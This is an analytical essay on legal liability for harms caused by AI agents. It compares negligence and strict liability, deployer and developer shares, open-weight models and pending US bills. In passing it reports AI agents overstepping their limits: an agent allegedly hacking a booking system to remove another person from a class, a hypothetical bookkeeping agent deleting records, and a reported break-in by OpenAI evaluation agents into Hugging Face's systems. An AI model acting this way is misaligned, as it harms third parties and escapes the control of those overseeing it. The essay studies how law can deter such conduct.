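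Even perfect enforcement of negligence law leaves some harm uncompensated, because a careful developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a careful firm also has too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity it carries out. Suppose that, after everyone has taken reasonable care, the clients of each bookkeeping service using the model still lose an average of 150 dollars a year in total. Clients would lose 150,000 dollars a year if a thousand services used the model and 150 million if a million did, and the developer would owe nothing in either case.

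Ramakrishnan thinks no liability rule is enough by itself, partly because the prospect of lawsuits can discourage openness about new risks. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for government institutions or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### Deployers or users first

The case for starting with the deployer rests on control:

1. The deployer decides what the AI agent is for and what it can access.
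2. The agent acts for the deployer, much as an employee acts for an employer.
3. Employers have to pay for the harm their employees negligently cause at work.
4. Therefore, the deployer should pay for the harm its agent causes.

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. Otherwise, a company could replace its writers, lawyers or doctors with cheaper AI and also escape liability for their mistakes. This is a good reason to hold the deployer liable, but it doesn't show that the developer should pay nothing.

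The first premise leaves out what the deployer can't control. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that the company in direct contact with the user may lack the knowledge, technical capacity or power to fix a problem. A small deployer can't retrain someone else's model, but it can deny the agent permission to delete anything, so it still deserves some of the responsibility.

The comparison with an employee is also incomplete, since an employer usually chooses and trains each worker. A deployer is more like a firm that hires a bookkeeper from an agency. If the agency had trained a thousand bookkeepers to throw away records when unsure, a court would have good reason to hold the agency responsible along with the firms that hired them.

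Making the user pay first is harder to defend. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. The user chose the goal but apparently not the method. Making him pay would be fairer if he had told the agent to hack the system or had known it probably would.

### Joint liability with contribution

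The fourth position starts from the victim's situation rather than from the companies' conduct:

1. The victim usually can't tell which company's part of the system failed.
2. The companies have better evidence, and can divide the cost by contract beforehand or through contribution claims afterwards.
3. A victim who did nothing wrong should not go unpaid while the companies argue.
4. Therefore, the victim should be able to collect the whole loss from any company that is liable.

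This is already the rule for defective products in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply it to all frontier developers involved in creating a model and divide the cost among them by causal contribution.

The second premise is weaker for small deployers, which usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. The model bill addresses this by voiding contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer.

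The objection to the third premise is that a solvent company may have to pay a bankrupt company's share, though if it didn't, the blameless client would bear that loss. A more serious limitation is that joint liability determines only who pays the client first. The companies still need a rule for dividing the final cost among themselves, and that rule affects how careful each of them is.

### When both companies can prevent the harm

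Suppose the developer finds a cheaper fix than full retraining, one that halves the number of deletions for 100,000 dollars a year, or 100 dollars per service. Each deployer can still buy better backups for 500 dollars a year. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the user.

With neither precaution, the expected loss is 3,000 dollars a year per service. The developer's fix alone reduces it to 1,500 dollars, the backups alone to 300, and both together to 150. Using both is cheapest, because the precautions cost 600 dollars and the remaining expected loss is 150, for a total of 750.

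The table assumes that each company does whatever costs it least, that courts judge carelessness correctly, and that the companies don't make a separate deal.

| Rule | Developer makes the fix | Deployer buys backups | Total cost per service | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays the whole loss | Yes | No | 1,600 dollars | Developer |
| Deployer pays the whole loss | No | Yes | 800 dollars | Deployer |
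| Each pays half | No | Yes | 800 dollars | Both |
| Each pays only if careless | Yes | Yes | 750 dollars | Client |
| Developer pays, but a careless deployer reimburses half | Yes | Yes | 750 dollars | Developer |

If one company bears the whole loss, the other has no financial reason to help reduce it. For example, if the developer pays for everything, the deployer saves no money by keeping backups.

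No fixed split of the loss makes it worthwhile for both the developer to make its fix and the deployer to buy backups. Once the backups are in place, the fix prevents only 150 dollars of loss, so the developer must bear more than 67% of the loss before spending 100 dollars on it is worthwhile. The deployer must bear more than 37% before it will buy backups, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

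The last rule in the table works because the deployer can avoid all liability by being careful. The developer therefore expects to bear the remaining loss itself, so it makes the fix. The deployer's contribution must be more than a third of the loss, though not necessarily half, or paying it would be cheaper than buying backups. On these numbers, the developer's final share should be the whole loss if the deployer was careful, and less than two-thirds if it was not.

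This combines strict liability for the developer with negligence for the deployer, and it compensates the client. However, the court must recognise that the deployer was careless to go without backups. If it wrongly excused the deployer, the result would be the same as in the first row.

The companies may be able to make up for a poor rule by bargaining with each other, as Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If the developer pays for every loss, each deployer's backups save the developer 1,350 dollars a year. The developer could offer a 500-dollar discount to deployers that install backups and still save money. But it would have to check a thousand backup systems, and a deployer could accept the discount and let its backups fail.

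The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts deployers from its strict liability but preserves existing negligence claims, so a careless deployer could still be liable. But a victim who can collect from a rich developer without proving fault has little reason to sue anyone else. This may not matter much if only the developer could have prevented the catastrophe, as when a model helps someone design a weapon. It matters more if an agent shuts down a hospital because the deployer gave it access to systems it didn't need.

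### Losses too large to pay

The calculations also assume that everyone can pay. Suppose the deployer has only 10,000 dollars. It faces a 3% chance each year of causing a 100,000-dollar loss, but it can't lose more than it has, so its expected cost is 300 dollars instead of 3,000. Better backups would reduce that to 30 dollars, saving the deployer 270 dollars, but they cost 500, so it won't buy them even if it is liable for the whole loss.

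Mandatory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that covers the full 100,000 dollars would expect to pay out 2,700 dollars less a year for a deployer with good backups, so it could offer a discount much larger than the cost of the backups. But the insurer has to check the backups, or the deployer will have even less reason to maintain them.

Large developers face the same problem with catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 100 billion dollars in damage, and a precaution costing 15 million dollars a year would reduce its annual probability from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worthwhile because it would prevent 100 million dollars of expected loss a year. But if the developer can pay at most 10 billion dollars, strict liability isn't enough to make it act, because the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only 10 million dollars a year, from 20 million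 to 10 million.

Negligence works better here because a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the full 20 million dollars. Shavell explained this advantage in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). But a developer with only 5 billion dollars would save just 10 million by taking the precaution, so it would skip it under either rule. A court also has to determine which precaution was reasonable, which may be hard for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

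A serious weakness in the model bill is that many of the losses the Future of Life Institute describes as too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb would also be too large for a developer. Strict liability can still deter a company from causing a $1 billion loss that it can afford to pay, but it adds little deterrence for damage beyond the point where the company goes bankrupt.

Weil proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could easily have happened, courts add punitive damages to account for the risk of harm too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose the kind of failure behind the 100-billion-dollar catastrophe also causes 100 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, and the developer could pay only 10 billion dollars after the catastrophe. Adding 900 million dollars to the damages for each smaller accident would make the developer take account of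 the remaining 90 billion.

That would work well if the ratio were known, but nobody knows it. If there were 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, the right addition would be 90 million dollars, and a court using the first figure would add ten times too much. There may also be no smaller accidents to learn from.

In the nuclear industry, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 instead requires operators of commercial reactors to have insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it caps their liability. A similar fund for AI would pay more victims than one bankrupt developer could. It might also give developers a reason to monitor one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. A cap would again let developers disregard the largest losses when deciding how much to spend on safety, so direct safety rules would still be necessary for these.

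### Open-weight models

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and usually modify it. The developer can't update or recall those copies, or see how most people use them. If the bookkeeping model were open, its developer could publish a warning about the deletions and release a better version, but couldn't stop anyone from using the old one.

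Some argue that a developer that releases a model's weights should be liable for less, since other people control what happens after release. Others argue that the developer should be more careful before releasing weights, because it can't undo the release. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if somebody else had modified the model.

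*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that liability shouldn't depend on whether an AI system is open source. It compares special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from paying for the harm they caused. Giving something away may be generous and useful, but the giver still has to take care. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) also calls for open and closed generative AI to meet the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

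AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues, by contrast, that many proposed reforms would discourage developing the most capable open models. It notes that California, New York and several other states have considered making frontier developers liable for others' misuse or modification of their models.

The economic arguments conflict, but two of them support ordinary negligence rather than strict liability for small losses caused by open models. First, a developer that gives its model away can't spread the cost of accidents through its prices, so strict liability may lead it not to publish. Second, deployers can do more to prevent harm when a model is open. A deployer with the weights can retrain the model to stop deleting records, which it usually can't do with a closed model.

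These arguments don't support immunity for an open developer, which can still test its model for deletions before release and publish the results. The case for holding the developer liable is much stronger for a catastrophe that no deployer could prevent, such as a criminal using the model to make a biological weapon, because the decision to publish may be the last effective safeguard.

### Dividing liability by the source of the problem

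Kretschmer and colleagues propose deciding who is liable by asking two questions about the AI system's data. The first is whether the problem is "exogenous" (independent of what the provider or users do) or "endogenous" (a result of their behaviour, as when someone tries to trick the system). The second is whether the system stays the same after deployment or keeps changing as new data arrive.

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System continuously updated |
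|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer | Developer |
| Endogenous | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Software that reads number plates at a car park is an example of a system deployed once. If the country changes its plate design, the problem is exogenous and the developer has to supply an update. If a driver uses a fake plate, the problem is endogenous and the car park operator is responsible for preventing the resulting loss. A chatbot that learns from its users is an example of a continuously updated system. Both its developer and its deployer should guard against people who deliberately feed it biased data, because either company's choices can make this easier.

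Suppose first that the model in the deleted-records case doesn't change after release. The client's lawyer could argue that the training data contained too few vague requests. That looks like an exogenous gap in the data, so the developer would owe the full 100,000 dollars. The developer could reply that the vague wording came from the deployer and the user, which would make the problem endogenous and leave the whole loss with the deployer. The definitions support either reading, because vague wording depends on what people do but isn't an attempt to trick the system.

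If the model is updated with data from bookkeepers' requests, the developer is liable on both readings, either alone or jointly with the deployer. That seems better, because the developer can learn from earlier deletions and correct the model. But the scheme still doesn't determine how the two companies should divide the cost, and it leaves out the user's share.

The scheme is more convincing as a way to assign repairs. Kretschmer and colleagues want developers and deployers of continuously updated systems to have a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and they would not let a developer pass this duty to its customers by contract. A developer could escape liability only if it had sufficiently disclosed the system's inputs. A deployer that knew what the model had learned from might spot the gap before a client lost anything.

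For open-source AI, the same framework places liability first on the deployer that adapts the model for a particular purpose. This makes sense if the adaptation caused the problem. But if the original model deleted records before anyone adapted it, the developer contributed as much to the harm as it would have with a closed model.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make developers the main defendants. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. In the press release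 *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue the company that made it.

A deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the deleted-records case, this could leave the developer with the whole loss and give the deployer little reason to buy backups. The result would differ if the court treated the deployer as the bookkeeping agent's developer.

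The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve their clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and keep it up to date. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

This safe harbour would reward disclosure that lawsuits might otherwise discourage, and a professional who understood a model's limits could use it more safely. But the professional would bear more of the cost of flaws that only the developer could fix. The self-employed bookkeeper might not count as a professional under the act, and the developer would then get no protection in the deleted-records case.

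A third approach is the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, March 2026).

The debate became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in the break-in. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so the incident is a poor test of how to divide responsibility among separate companies.

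At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Hawley summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". The law professor Paul Ohm said that state and federal laws might already apply, but urged senators to consider strict liability for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability limited to those harms would not cover the deleted records. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China.

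Hawley had announced a bill on hacking by AI agents the day before the hearing. He and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced it by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call describes the bill as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes liability for developers that fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a merely careless developer would escape liability under the first standard but not the second.

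Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

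The Trump administration also says it wants developers to pay, but it prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports Weil's objection that, under current law, AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and no one would be liable. If Weil is right, existing law can't provide the deterrent Bessent is relying on.

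By mid-October, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and the CLAIM Act was still a draft. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
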